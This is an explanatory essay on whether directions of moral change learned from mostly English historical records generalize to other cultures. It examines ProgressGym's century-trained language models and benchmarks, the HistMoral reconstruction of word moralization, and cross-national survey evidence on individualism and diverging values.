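# Does a direction of moral change learned from one civilization's record generalize across cultures?

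## What it means for a direction of moral change to carry over to another culture

A society's moral values change over time, and the change leaves traces in its books, its answers to opinion surveys and the accounts of historians and travellers. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists now quantify this material to estimate which way the values moved. Much of this work started from Western sources, most of them in English. It is an open question whether a pattern of change found in these sources also holds in societies with a different history.

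Someone who has read only English books written since 1200 has seen the church lose authority, slavery go from accepted to outlawed, and women win the vote. If asked to forecast moral change in China, this reader has one pattern to offer: more personal freedom, less religion, and concern for a wider range of people. The forecast may be right, but English books can't show that it is, because they follow one history. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on a similar record, text from 1221 to 2022 that is almost all English, so that AI systems could learn from it how moral progress works.

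Philosophers made this kind of inference long before computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* recounts that Hegel arranged world history in four stages of growing freedom, from China, India and Persia through Greece and Rome to his own Prussia. Few philosophers of progress still accept his metaphysics, and many criticize his reading of history as Eurocentric. The statistical version of the inference deserves some of the same suspicion, though researchers can test it.

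### A direction as the difference between two profiles

A society's value profile at a given date is its list of scores on a chosen set of values, such as personal autonomy, religious authority and care for outsiders. Subtracting an earlier profile from a later one, value by value, gives the direction of moral change between the two dates, which is a vector of rises and falls. The change need not be an improvement, so a society in which cruelty became more popular would also have a direction of moral change.

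Here are two societies, with invented numbers.

| Value | A, earlier | A, later | A, change | B, earlier | B, later | B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Religious authority | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Care for outsiders | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

A common way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when the rises and falls stand in the same proportions, 0 when the vectors are at right angles, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. To compute it, multiply the two changes value by value, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

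- Sum of products: (0.4 × 0.3) + (−0.3 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.13
- Length of A's change: √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.54
- Length of B's change: √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.37
- Cosine similarity: 0.13 / (0.54 × 0.37) ≈ 0.65

Religious authority fell in A and rose in B, so anyone who used A to forecast B would have got that value wrong. The score is still 0.65, which suggests decent agreement, because the shared rise in autonomy is large enough to hide the error. A score this high is not unusual with only three values, since two directions drawn at random reach it about 18 percent of the time. With 19 values, that would happen about once in a thousand draws. Real data would reach it by chance more often, because moral values tend to move in clusters, and a list of 19 may contain only a handful that move independently.

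The table also shows why direction differs from level. Autonomy rose in both societies, but the gap between them grew from 0.2 to 0.3. Societies moving in the same direction can diverge (the gap widens) or converge (the gap shrinks). The later profiles of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.95, but a close resemblance at one date doesn't mean that two societies changed alike.

A direction of moral change estimated in one society transfers to another if it predicts how values change there, provided the second society's data were not used in the estimate. This condition is easy to break. For example, a "global" trend computed from a hundred countries, including China, will fit China partly because China's data went into it.

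Much also depends on which values go into the list. *Understanding the Persistence of Traditional Values in Modern Society* (2025) compared Chinese survey answers from 2006 and 2017. The average score for reciprocal filial piety, which means gratitude toward parents and care for them, rose from 5.86 to 6.09. The score for authoritarian filial piety, which means suppressing one's own wishes in favour of theirs, fell from 4.82 to 4.67. The English reader would probably expect respect for parents to weaken in China as personal freedom grows, but a list with a single entry for it, averaging the two scores, would have shown almost no movement (5.34 to 5.38) and missed both changes.

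### Same trend, same cause, same verdict

The claim that English moral history "applies" to China can be descriptive (the same trend occurs there), causal (the same cause is at work there) or normative (the same change would be an improvement there). Writers often shift from one meaning to another, but each needs its own evidence.

The descriptive claim has some support. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, start from an earlier finding that opinion on 27 moral issues shifted in almost identical ways in the United States and the United Kingdom over half a century. In both countries, acceptance of homosexuality rose fast, acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and acceptance of the death penalty fell. They then looked for a common pattern in surveys from 94 societies, covering 33 issues. They split the societies at random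 into two halves, calculated the average change on each issue in each half, and correlated the two lists. Over 300 such splits, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. They entered both sides of every issue, with opposite signs, which makes this correlation the same quantity as the cosine above. The result is good evidence for a common average pattern. It is much weaker evidence about any single country, because an average over dozens of societies hides those that moved the other way.

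If the trend does recur, there are several competing explanations for it. Strimling and colleagues favour moral argument theory, according to which arguments from harm, fairness and liberty persuade nearly everyone, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity persuade only moral conservatives. On this theory, opinion drifts toward whichever side has the better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, even if nothing else in the society changes. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* lists several accounts, including World Society Theory, which attributes the shift to the spread of global cultural scripts. Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard, in *Literary Fiction Indicates Early Modernization in China Prior to Western Influence*, cite a long line of research that links it to economic development.

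These accounts agree about much of the past and disagree about the cases a forecaster cares about. Picture a country that stays poor and has little contact with the outside. If arguments drive the change, its values should drift anyway. If global scripts drive it, they should mostly stay put, and if development drives it, they should wait for growth. Evidence of the kind that Zhong and colleagues draw from Chinese fiction, with signs of modernization before Western influence, bears on the choice, because it would count against copying as the whole story. (Galton's problem, the difficulty that societies which copy one another or share ancestors are not independent cases, makes that choice hard in general.)

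A shared cause may not produce a shared trend either. Studies of medieval Europe suggest that broader forms of trust took root only after the Church restricted marriage within the extended family, which could mean that tight kinship narrows moral concern. *Psychological Change and Kinship Intensity in China over Two Millennia* examined the link in Chinese texts from 770 BCE to 1911 CE. One of the researchers reports in Sixth Tone's *How AI Allows Us to Talk With Ancient Chinese People* that intensive kinship in premodern China went with loyalty to the group and respect for authority, as expected, but also with a surprisingly high level of care. This association does not prove that strong clans made people kinder, especially since the team scored the texts with modern Western questionnaires, but it makes it risky to assume that looser family ties would have the same moral effect in China as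 in Europe. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* proposes modeling how the data arise in each population, then using the model to derive which estimates can be projected from one population to another.

The causes of a moral change can be hard to identify even within one society. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout the empire. On a list of values this would look like a jump in care for outsiders, but Buchanan and Powell note in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that some historians suspect he wanted to quell unrest, raise taxes or find recruits for the army. A forecaster who took the edict for a change of heart, rather than a fiscal measure, would expect later emperors to show more care for outsiders.

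That leaves the normative claim. Buchanan and Powell divide the statement that a change is an improvement into a descriptive element, that the change occurred, and a normative element, that the new state of affairs is morally better. The Blog of the APA's *vindicating moral progress* (2021) makes the same distinction between the criteria for progress and whether events have met them. In the surveys of 25 countries, Strimling and colleagues found that the odds of a respondent supporting equal rights for immigrants fell by about a fifth per decade. A narrower, preregistered analysis gave a smaller fall that might be zero. If the larger estimate is right, the trend was broad, but it was a change for the worse by the standard of moral universalism, which requires equal concern for everyone. Their own theory had predicted a rise.

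Whether a change is an improvement also doesn't depend on whether a pattern from another culture's history predicts it. The end of foot-binding in China was an improvement by almost any standard, whether or not a pattern from English history would have predicted it. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) surveys the dispute over which standard to use and whether one that grew out of Western history is fair to other societies.

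### Four kinds of record

Every estimate of a direction depends on a record, meaning the surviving texts, survey answers or coded descriptions that a researcher uses to infer a society's values.

Repeated surveys are the most direct source on people's moral views. The largest, the World Values Survey, has run since 1981 in over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population. The European University Institute lists seven completed waves, the last from 2017 to 2022, and an eighth, for which data collection began in January 2024. Coverage of individual questions is patchier. Strimling and colleagues had data on change in attitudes to divorce for 93 countries, but on change in attitudes to killing in self-defence for only 16, and some societies had answered a question only twice. The short time span is a larger limit. Atari and Henrich point out in *Historical Psychology* that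 experiments and comparisons between living populations reach back only a few decades, which is why they turn to texts.

In 2010 Google released counts of how often words appear in books from 1500 onward, covering more than 500 billion words, according to the Psychonomic Society's *#PSBigData*. These counts show that the use of a word changed, but finding out how its meaning changed takes close study of the contexts in which it appears. The counts also cover only published writers and scanned books. Google's Chinese collection, for instance, consists of books held by Western libraries.

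Older literary and historical texts go back even further in the few places with a long written tradition. Xue (2026), in *History as Evolution*, follows religious and moral themes through roughly 1,500 years of Chinese poetry. The poems preserve praise and blame, whereas an administrative file would record only the event. Educated men wrote most of what survives, and there are few poems for any one county in a short period. Local gazetteers, the official descriptions of a county's customs and events, fill some of that gap, but mainly for the later centuries.

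Societies that left no writing of their own can be studied through coded databases. To build these, scholars read reports by archaeologists, historians or ethnographers and answer a fixed list of questions about each society, such as whether it kept slaves or whether its gods punished wrongdoing. The databases cover a wider range of societies than any other kind of record, but the answers are coarse. Many societies described by ethnographers also have only one entry, from around the time of the fieldwork, which can't show a direction of change.

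All four kinds raise the problem of measurement invariance, the condition that a question or word list measures the same thing in every society or period compared. An eighth-century Chinese poet and a survey respondent in 2017 may both praise devotion to parents but have different conduct in mind.

### Whose direction is it?

Phrases like "Chinese values" and "Western civilization" describe very large populations as if their members agreed with one another. A study of work-related values found that about 80 percent of the variation was within countries, North Carolina State University reported. For individualism, only 16.6 percent was between countries. The shares could differ for moral values, but these figures are a reason not to treat a national average as the outlook of a whole people.

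*Psychological Change and Kinship Intensity in China over Two Millennia* covers 270 prefectures and finds large regional variation and no steady trend over time. Collectivism declined, for example, when a colder climate cut grain yields between the third and sixth centuries, and whether a community farmed or herded animals made a large difference to its views. Religion and morality also change unevenly in Xue's poems. Daoism is prominent from the early medieval period through the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) and then declines, while filial piety rises around the Song. When values change this unevenly, the choice of start and end dates can reverse the sign of an entry in the vector. The English reader can therefore be right or wrong only about a direction between stated dates, for stated values, among the people whose words survive.

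The English record has the same problem. Defenders of slavery and abolitionists published in the same language in the same decades, and an average over their books describes neither camp. In moral argument theory, the average moves only because of this kind of disagreement. On this theory, moral liberals shift first, and conservatives follow because they hear the liberals' opinions increasingly often.

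Even careful international data can cover only part of a country's population. Strimling and colleagues left Arab respondents out of one of their two Israeli series because the survey did not initially include them. For the same reason, they used only the Flemish region for Belgium, so the Belgian trend in that series describes only Flanders.

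## How an AI system learned a direction from nine centuries of mostly English text

ProgressGym is the clearest attempt so far to have AI systems learn a direction of moral change. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, built it as a collection of historical texts, language models and tests. The models learned from much the same books as the imaginary English reader.

Qiu and colleagues worry about a danger they call value lock-in. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer today, so the models pick up today's moral errors and may then reinforce them in the people who use them. A chatbot trained on the respectable opinions of 1700 would have defended slavery to users who asked about it. Their remedy, progress alignment, is to train AI systems on how values have changed as well as on what they are now, so that the systems can keep up with the change or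 anticipate it.

### Turning old books into modern English

The record comes from four collections totaling 38 gigabytes. In the table, the share of text is the number of documents times their average length, rounded.

| Collection | Years | Documents | Share of text | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 1221–2011 | 3,130 | 3% | 89.9% |
| Early English Books Online | 1473–1865 | 60,221 | 18% | 99.98% |
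| Pile of Law | 1710–2022 | 1,752,484 | 69% | 100% |
| Internet Archive | 1770–2010 | 13,319 | 11% | 94.6% |

Qiu and colleagues report that 99.94 percent of the documents in the collection are in English. Most of the documents are short legal ones, and by length the English share is closer to 99 percent.

Some of the medieval part of the record is European church literature in much later English translations. The sample text for 1269, for example, is *The Lady Poverty*, an allegory about Francis of Assisi that an anonymous Franciscan wrote in Latin. The collection holds an English translation and labels its culture as English.

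The changing mix of sources is a bigger problem. Before 1473, every text comes from Project Gutenberg, the smallest collection. Early English printed books then become the main source. Legal documents, many of them American, enter in 1710, and books from the US Library of Congress follow in 1770. By the time the campaign against slavery begins, the record has shifted toward American texts and different genres, so part of any direction learned from it is the difference between English sermons and American court opinions.

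The changing mix of sources could affect one of the project's own findings. Qiu and colleagues traced five themes through the texts and found that religion peaks in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth. They link the peak to the Reformation and the drop to the Enlightenment, scientific discoveries and political revolutions. They may be right, but court opinions contain less religion than sermons in any century, so adding the legal collection could produce a drop even if nobody's beliefs had changed. The team lists the changing mix among its limitations and suggests reweighting the sources.

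The curves also depend on how GPT-4, a modern model, interprets the texts. GPT-4 rated a random sample for each theme on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simpler statistical model learned to predict those ratings and scored the rest. On texts held back for checking, the simpler model accounted for 62 percent of the variation in GPT-4's ratings of liberalism, but only 34 percent for uncertainty avoidance. Even a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce any mistakes GPT-4 made in interpreting sixteenth-century texts.

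Before training the historical models on the texts, the team ran the texts through Mistral-7B, a small modern language model chosen for its low cost. The team instructed it to repair scanning errors, remove editors' notes and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English, as faithfully as possible. A sample from 1491 now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The passage is about caring for the dying, so the original phrase probably meant someone who was likely to die.

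That slip is harmless, but the same translation step also changes the moral vocabulary. "Charity" in a religious text of 1500 usually meant love of God and neighbour. If the translation keeps the word, modern readers will think of giving to the needy, and if it uses "love", the sense of religious duty is lost. Either way, the modern model's wording alters the medieval value before anyone measures it, which builds a failure of measurement invariance into the data.

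### A model for every century

The team then further trained Llama 3, a modern language model from Meta, on the texts of one century at a time. They did this with two sizes of the model (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), producing 18 historical language models that cover the thirteenth century to the twenty-first. Each has one version that continues a text and another that answers questions, and Qiu and colleagues released all 36. To teach the models to answer questions without giving them modern opinions, they used about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had judged to be timeless and free of values.

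But Llama 3 already reflected modern opinions. Meta had trained it on trillions of words of mostly recent text, and further training on a few gigabytes of old books can only adjust what it learned. When the team asked the larger thirteenth-century model how God and the King are related, its answer described God as the ultimate ruler and added that in "many monarchies" people often consider the King to be God's appointee. The deference fits the period, but the detached comparison of monarchies reads like a modern encyclopedia. Models trained from scratch on old texts would avoid this mixture, though they would have far less text to learn from.

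To turn each model into a value profile, the researchers gave it a moral questionnaire with 19 dimensions:

- five basic rules: do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom or deprive of pleasure
- five social rules: do not deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and do your duty
- five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity
- four worldviews: traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated

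The question set started with 1,868 questions from existing instruments and grew to 5,104, partly through new scenarios written by a language model. In one question, a student who has missed a graded assignment can either accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy. Another is about whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. The tested model's score on each dimension is based on how likely it is to pick a designated answer, averaged over several wordings of each question.

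The questionnaire also reflects particular cultures, because its worldview questions come from an instrument that researchers developed to map the outlooks of people in the Netherlands and the United States. Although the project's leading example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, none of the 19 dimensions directly measures how widely moral concern extends. If a society stopped enslaving outsiders, its scores might show more opposition to depriving people of freedom, or they might not change.

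In the formal definition of the score, the designated answer is always the "progressively-inclined" one. Taken literally, this would build a direction into the measurement, since somebody would have decided in advance which answers count as progressive. The printed examples suggest a milder reading. The first answer in them follows the rule or gives weight to the concern in question, and for the team-player question that means siding with the group, which few people would call the progressive choice. If the first answer is the designated one, "progressively-inclined" is a poor label for "scores high on this dimension", and still an awkward phrase in the definition of a neutral measure.

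To test whether the 18 models reflect the values of their centuries, Qiu and colleagues compared the models' profiles by cosine similarity. On worldviews, models from distant centuries generally resembled each other less than neighbouring ones, with some exceptions. On the five moral concerns, all nine centuries looked much alike. The team read this as a sign that basic morality has been fairly stable. The similarity could equally come from Llama 3's own morality, if training on historical text changed it little, and the team concedes that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. They later trained a second set of models, hoping to do better, and included an ordinary Llama 3 as a control.

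### Three tests for an AI that should keep up with history

ProgressGym treats history as a sequence of steps, one per century. At each step, an AI model must learn only from the questionnaire answers of that century's historical model. There are three tests.

PG-Follow measures how closely the AI model matches the values of the current century. The score is the cosine similarity between the model's value profile and the century's, added up over the steps, with a maximum of 8.

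PG-Predict tests whether an AI model resembles centuries still to come. For each century, it takes the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. If there were only three centuries and the model's similarities to them, from earliest to latest, were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the highest values from each century onward would be the same three numbers, for a total of 2.4. If the similarities were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the highest value would be 0.9 each time, for a total of 2.7. Both models have the same average similarity, but the one that more closely resembles the latest century scores higher. The maximum score in the actual test is 45.

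In PG-Coevolve, the AI model and the public influence each other. A historical model represents the public. At each step, the researchers train it first on the answers of the next century's model, to imitate the normal course of history, and then on the AI model's answers, to imitate the influence of AI. They then compare the resulting model with the real later centuries and score the match, again out of 45. An AI that held the public back would lower the score, so this test comes closest to the original worry about lock-in.

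### From −1 to +3

An AI model can approach these tests by following or extrapolating. Following means training on the current century's preferences, then training again when the next century arrives. Extrapolating means training on a forecast of later preferences.

The forecast is simple arithmetic. For every pair of possible answers, the team records +1 if a century's model prefers the first and −1 if it prefers the second. It then fits a polynomial through the most recent values and reads off where the curve goes next. With x(j) for the preference in century j, n for the current century, M for the order of the polynomial and K for the number of centuries ahead, the forecast is

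x(n+K) = Σ x(j) · Π (n+K−k) / (j−k)

where j runs over the last M+1 centuries and, for each j, k runs over the others. The paper's Theorem 1 states the formula for the quantity that the training optimizes, which comes to the same thing because that quantity adds up over the preferences.

The simplest case extends a straight line through two centuries one step ahead (M = 1, K = 1). The current century gets a weight of 2 and the previous one −1. If the preference was −1 last century and is +1 now, the forecast is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3. A historical model's preference can't be 3, so the team treats the number as a strength and puts three copies of the pair into the training data, with a cap of five copies.

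The main text of the paper gives a different rule, in which the forecast must make the M-th difference between successive values equal zero. With M = 1, the next value must equal the current one, so the forecast is +1 and extrapolating is the same as following. A straight line needs the second difference to be zero, so the printed exponent looks too low by one. The preprint and the conference proceedings print the same condition. A footnote describes following as extrapolation of order 0, which fits the theorem, because order 0 then repeats the current value. The printed condition would instead set every future preference to zero. The code, in the repository of PKU-Alignment (2024), the research group behind the project, would show which rule produced the published scores. The group was still updating the repository in March 2025.

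The difference is large for the second version that the team tested, which fits a curve through three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead (M = 2, K = 2). The theorem gives weights of 3, −8 and 6, from the oldest century to the newest. If the first century rejects a moral reform and the next two accept it, as with a settled achievement such as the abolition of slavery, the preferences are −1, +1 and +1. The forecast is −3 − 8 + 6 = −5, whereas the printed condition would give +1. The curve rises, flattens and bends back down, so the AI model would train on a strong preference *against* the reform because the reform has stayed accepted.

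### Following did as well as forecasting

The team tested the smaller models with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. The team also compared building on the previous century's model with starting afresh each time. Where both results exist, the table gives the better one.

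| | Follow, RLHF (of 8) | Follow, DPO (of 8) | Predict, RLHF (of 45) | Predict, DPO (of 45) | Coevolve, RLHF (of 45) | Coevolve, DPO (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | failed | 36.54 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | failed | 38.96 |

With DPO, simple following beat both kinds of extrapolation on PG-Predict, the test designed to measure foresight. The ranking is the same whether or not the AI model starts afresh each century. Following beat straight-line extrapolation by only about 1 percent, and the results have no margins of error, so they don't prove that forecasting hurts, but they give no reason to think it helped.

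With RLHF the order reverses and the curve scores higher. But RLHF often damaged the models so badly that they could no longer answer questions, and the team scored those rounds as zero on these two tests. One variant of the straight-line method got 0.58 out of 8 on PG-Follow. Some of the differences in the RLHF columns therefore come from training runs that broke down, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the curve's lead on PG-Follow to its stability. They call the results "exploratory and far from conclusive".

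With DPO, extrapolation did better on PG-Coevolve, where the curve scored 38.96 and following scored 36.65. With RLHF, following had the best score, 38.65, so this test doesn't clearly favour one approach either.

High scores are also easier to get than they look. Most entries in a profile come from likelihoods, which are never negative, and two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For lists of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1, it averages about 0.75. At that rate, an AI model with arbitrary values would score about 6 out of 8 on PG-Follow, not far below the best result of 7.03. The published results don't include a model that never updates, which would be a useful comparison.

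The underlying problem is that all three tests compare levels, while the project is about direction. If the profiles of the nine centuries are much alike, an AI model can closely resemble the future without having learned anything about how values change. The future in these tests is also always a later part of the same mostly English record, so PG-Predict can show whether one tradition's past predicts its later course, but it doesn't test transfer to another society.

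### How neutral is a score that favours the later century?

To guard against misuse, Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress. This is true of the forecasting formula, which extends good and bad trends alike.

The paper calls the scores on PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve measures of progress, but a model raises its scores by matching later centuries more closely. If someone built the same tests from German newspapers, with one step per year from 1925 to 1940, the AI model that best anticipated the values of 1940 would get the top score for moral progress. The tests don't assume which values will rise, but they do assume that whatever rises is an improvement. In support, the paper cites studies that it describes as showing a trend toward ideal morality, which is itself a substantive moral claim.

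Even if nine centuries are long enough for bad episodes to average out, as a defender could argue, following the long-run trend helps only if the trend is good, and judging that requires a standard from outside the record. A defender could also argue that freezing today's values is riskier than following a rough historical trend. This argument has some merit, because an AI system that can never revise its morals is worrying, but a system can be open to revision without basing its corrections on a historical trend.

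The project lead hopes to achieve more than the project has tested. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, the lead describes a form of alignment that, with enough computing power, "would converge upon perfect moral progress", but describes ProgressGym itself as still at an early stage. Such convergence assumes that every tradition has the same destination.

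Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their record doesn't represent most human cultures, and want to add texts from more of them. They also warn that this creates a statistical problem, because texts from several cultures no longer come from a single process. If a forecaster pooled English and Chinese texts, and the Chinese ones were plentiful in some centuries and scarce in others, the average could shift even if neither society changed.

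The last limit that Qiu and colleagues state is the hardest to fix with more data. The formula can strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference between two existing answers, but it cannot add a question that nobody had thought to ask. Qiu and colleagues write that new concepts seem to have been a main force in past moral progress. A forecaster in 1600 could have extended the trend in attitudes to heresy or usury, but there was not yet a trend in attitudes to workplace harassment. They suggest that AI systems capable of moral philosophy might fill this gap, which would mean relying on arguments as well as on the record.

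### HistMoral: the moral standing of single concepts

A more modest approach is to study how people judged particular things, such as smoking or divorce, without asking whether there was moral progress. Early studies of this kind counted how often moral words appeared in each period. Xie and colleagues went further in 2019 by measuring how close a concept was to words for virtue and vice. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and computed them separately for each period.

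However, the words that appear near a term can be a misleading guide to whether people see it as a moral issue. "Cigarettes" may often appear near "law" because governments regulate them, even if nobody thinks that smoking is wrong. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues therefore start from word associations. Their system, HistMoral, uses a survey from 2011 to 2018 in which participants saw an English word and named the words it made them think of. The survey collected 100 responses for each of about 12,000 words.

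The survey yields two scores for a concept. Moral relevance is the share of responses that are moral words. Moral polarity shows whether those words are mostly positive or negative. It is calculated as (P − N) / (2T) + 1/2, where T is the number of responses, P the number of morally positive ones and N the number of morally negative ones. If 100 responses to "smoking" include 5 positive and 25 negative moral words, its relevance is 0.30 and its polarity is 0.40, which is slightly negative because the midpoint is 0.5.

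Nobody ran such a survey in 1850, so the researchers had to reconstruct the answers. They trained a neural network on American texts from the 2000s to predict the survey scores based on which words appear next to each other and how BERT, an earlier language model, represents each word in its sentences. They then applied the network to older texts, decade by decade, back to the 1850s, to produce a moral history of more than 20,000 concepts. The texts come from the Corpus of Historical American English, which holds over 400 million words. A second set of histories uses *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

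The network's scores for words it had not trained on correlated with the survey at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity, and slightly less well with the newspaper articles. They account for a little under half of the variation between words in the survey. For whole categories of concepts, such as crimes or family relationships, the correlation for relevance was 0.74, against 0.57 when the researchers asked GPT-4o to reproduce the same data. This is better validation than ProgressGym offers for its historical models, because it compares the network's scores with people's actual answers, although those people are modern.

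For the past, Ramezani and colleagues can only check whether the scores are plausible. Names of diseases scored far higher on moral relevance than random words, which fits earlier research on how people moralize illness. Countries and other parties to major wars scored higher on moral relevance and had a more negative polarity in wartime than in peacetime, though both differences were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. These checks make it likely that the scores measure something real. They can't show that the link between text and moral judgment was the same in the 1850s as in the 2000s, which the whole reconstruction assumes.

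In two of the long trends, supernatural beings, a category that includes gods and ghosts, lost moral relevance between the 1850s and the 2000s, while diseases gained it. The first trend looks like the secularization an English reader would expect. The second fits that reader's expectations less neatly, because if people had simply become more permissive, they would have attached less moral weight to illness over time.

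Ramezani and colleagues say that their results reflect the English-speaking population of the United States. They think the method could extend to other cultures because it builds on Moral Foundations Theory, which aims to explain both universal and culturally specific moral views. The list of moral words would have to change, though. The researchers removed "family", "mother", "father" and "child" because Americans so often use these words in contexts unrelated to morality. That is sensible for American newspapers, but in a Chinese record, where devotion to parents is a central virtue, it could hide much of the moral change that the method is supposed to find.

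## What surveys since 1981 show about value change across countries

Surveys sample a cross-section of a society, while word counts and historical language models rely on what a small part of it wrote. Researchers can therefore use surveys, most often the World Values Survey, to check whether values in the rest of the world moved in the same direction as in the English-speaking countries over the past four decades.

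In each wave, national teams give a common questionnaire to a new sample of adults, so the survey can track change in a population but not in individuals. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) defines the target population as everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private home, whatever their citizenship or language. Statistical weights correct small imbalances in age, sex, education and place of residence, but the samples may still miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

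The survey record also has many gaps. Most of the 1,011 questions in the combined data file were asked in fewer than half of the waves, and Jackson and Medvedev found only 40 questions about values that were asked in all seven. The set of countries also changes between waves. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the seventh. Such changes can distort a worldwide average, much as changes in the mix of texts can distort ProgressGym's trends.

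Many studies condense the answers into a single score. One of the best known is the political scientist Christian Welzel's emancipative values index, which measures support for personal autonomy, choice, equality and voice. It uses 12 questions, three for each of these components. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1, the three answers give a component score, and the index is the average of the four component scores. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique of the index, explains how it is built. The figures in the table come from *Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015). The average scores cover about 90 societies, and the changes cover 11 postindustrial ones.

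| Component | Subject of the three questions | Average score | Change, 1981–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified | 0.31 | +0.20 |
| Autonomy | Which qualities children should learn, such as independence and imagination | 0.44 | +0.18 |
| Voice | Whether free speech and a greater say for ordinary people should be priorities | 0.36 | +0.12 |
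| Equality | Whether men have a stronger claim to jobs, political leadership and university | 0.56 | +0.10 |

All four components rise in the right-hand column, which is close to the direction the English reader would expect. But a single score can hide a departure from that direction if some components rise while others fall, as happened with the two kinds of filial piety in China.

### Most countries became more individualist

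Santos, Varnum and Grossmann (2017), in *Global Increases in Individualism*, looked for a worldwide trend in individualism using 51 years of data from 78 countries. They measured individualist practices by household size, the divorce rate and the share of people living alone. They measured values by what people said about the importance of friends compared with family, the importance of teaching children to be independent, and whether self-expression should be a national goal.

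The Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World* gives a model-based estimate that individualism has risen about 12 percent worldwide since 1960. Practices became notably more individualist in 34 of 41 countries and substantially less so in four: Cameroon, Malawi, Malaysia and Mali. Values became substantially more individualist in 39 of 53 countries and less so in Armenia, China, Croatia, Ukraine and Uruguay. Most of the countries where values did not become more individualist were among the least developed. The exception was China, where values became less individualist while the economy grew.

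The World Values Survey began in 1981, so the first two decades of the trend depend on household and divorce records. These records are weaker evidence of moral views than survey answers are. People may live alone because they can afford to or because they have outlived a spouse, and a new law can raise the divorce rate even if people approve of divorce no more than before.

Alexander and colleagues studied the three questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, which are more plainly moral. Between the first and last surveys in 50 societies, an average of 17 years apart, acceptance rose by 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 societies and fell by more than 0.05 in five.

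That count makes the trend look a little more universal than it was, because a country that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. The latest scores were still 0.03 in Bangladesh and 0.05 in Zimbabwe, compared with 0.80 in Sweden. Sexual norms are also the part of the index that changed most in the postindustrial societies, which makes a shared direction easier to find there than in the rest of the index.

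### How countries can rise together and grow apart

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They used answers to the 40 recurring questions from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. For each question and wave, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages. If the standard deviation grows from wave to wave, the countries are moving further apart on that question.

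Countries diverged in their values on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most over whether homosexuality is justifiable, followed by euthanasia, the importance of obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. From the first wave to the last, the spread between countries grew by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience. Countries tended to diverge faster on questions more closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). The correlation for secular values was 0.19, which could easily be chance.

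The changing list of countries doesn't explain this result. Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The typical country was further from the world median in both later decades than in the 1990s, but no further away in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Most of the growth in divergence on the seven most divergent questions also came in the first five waves.

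Divergence is compatible with the worldwide rise in individualism, because societies can move in the same direction at different speeds. If acceptance of divorce rises from 50 to 80 percent in country A and from 30 to 40 percent in country B, the gap doubles from 20 points to 40. If acceptance then fell to 70 percent in A and rose to 50 percent in B, the two countries would converge while moving in opposite directions.

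Jackson and Medvedev give real examples of both. The table shows the first and last values for two pairs of countries. For Canada and Hong Kong, the period is roughly 2000 to 2020.

| Question | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan, 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
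| Obedience is important in a child | Australia, 39% to 18% | Pakistan, 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
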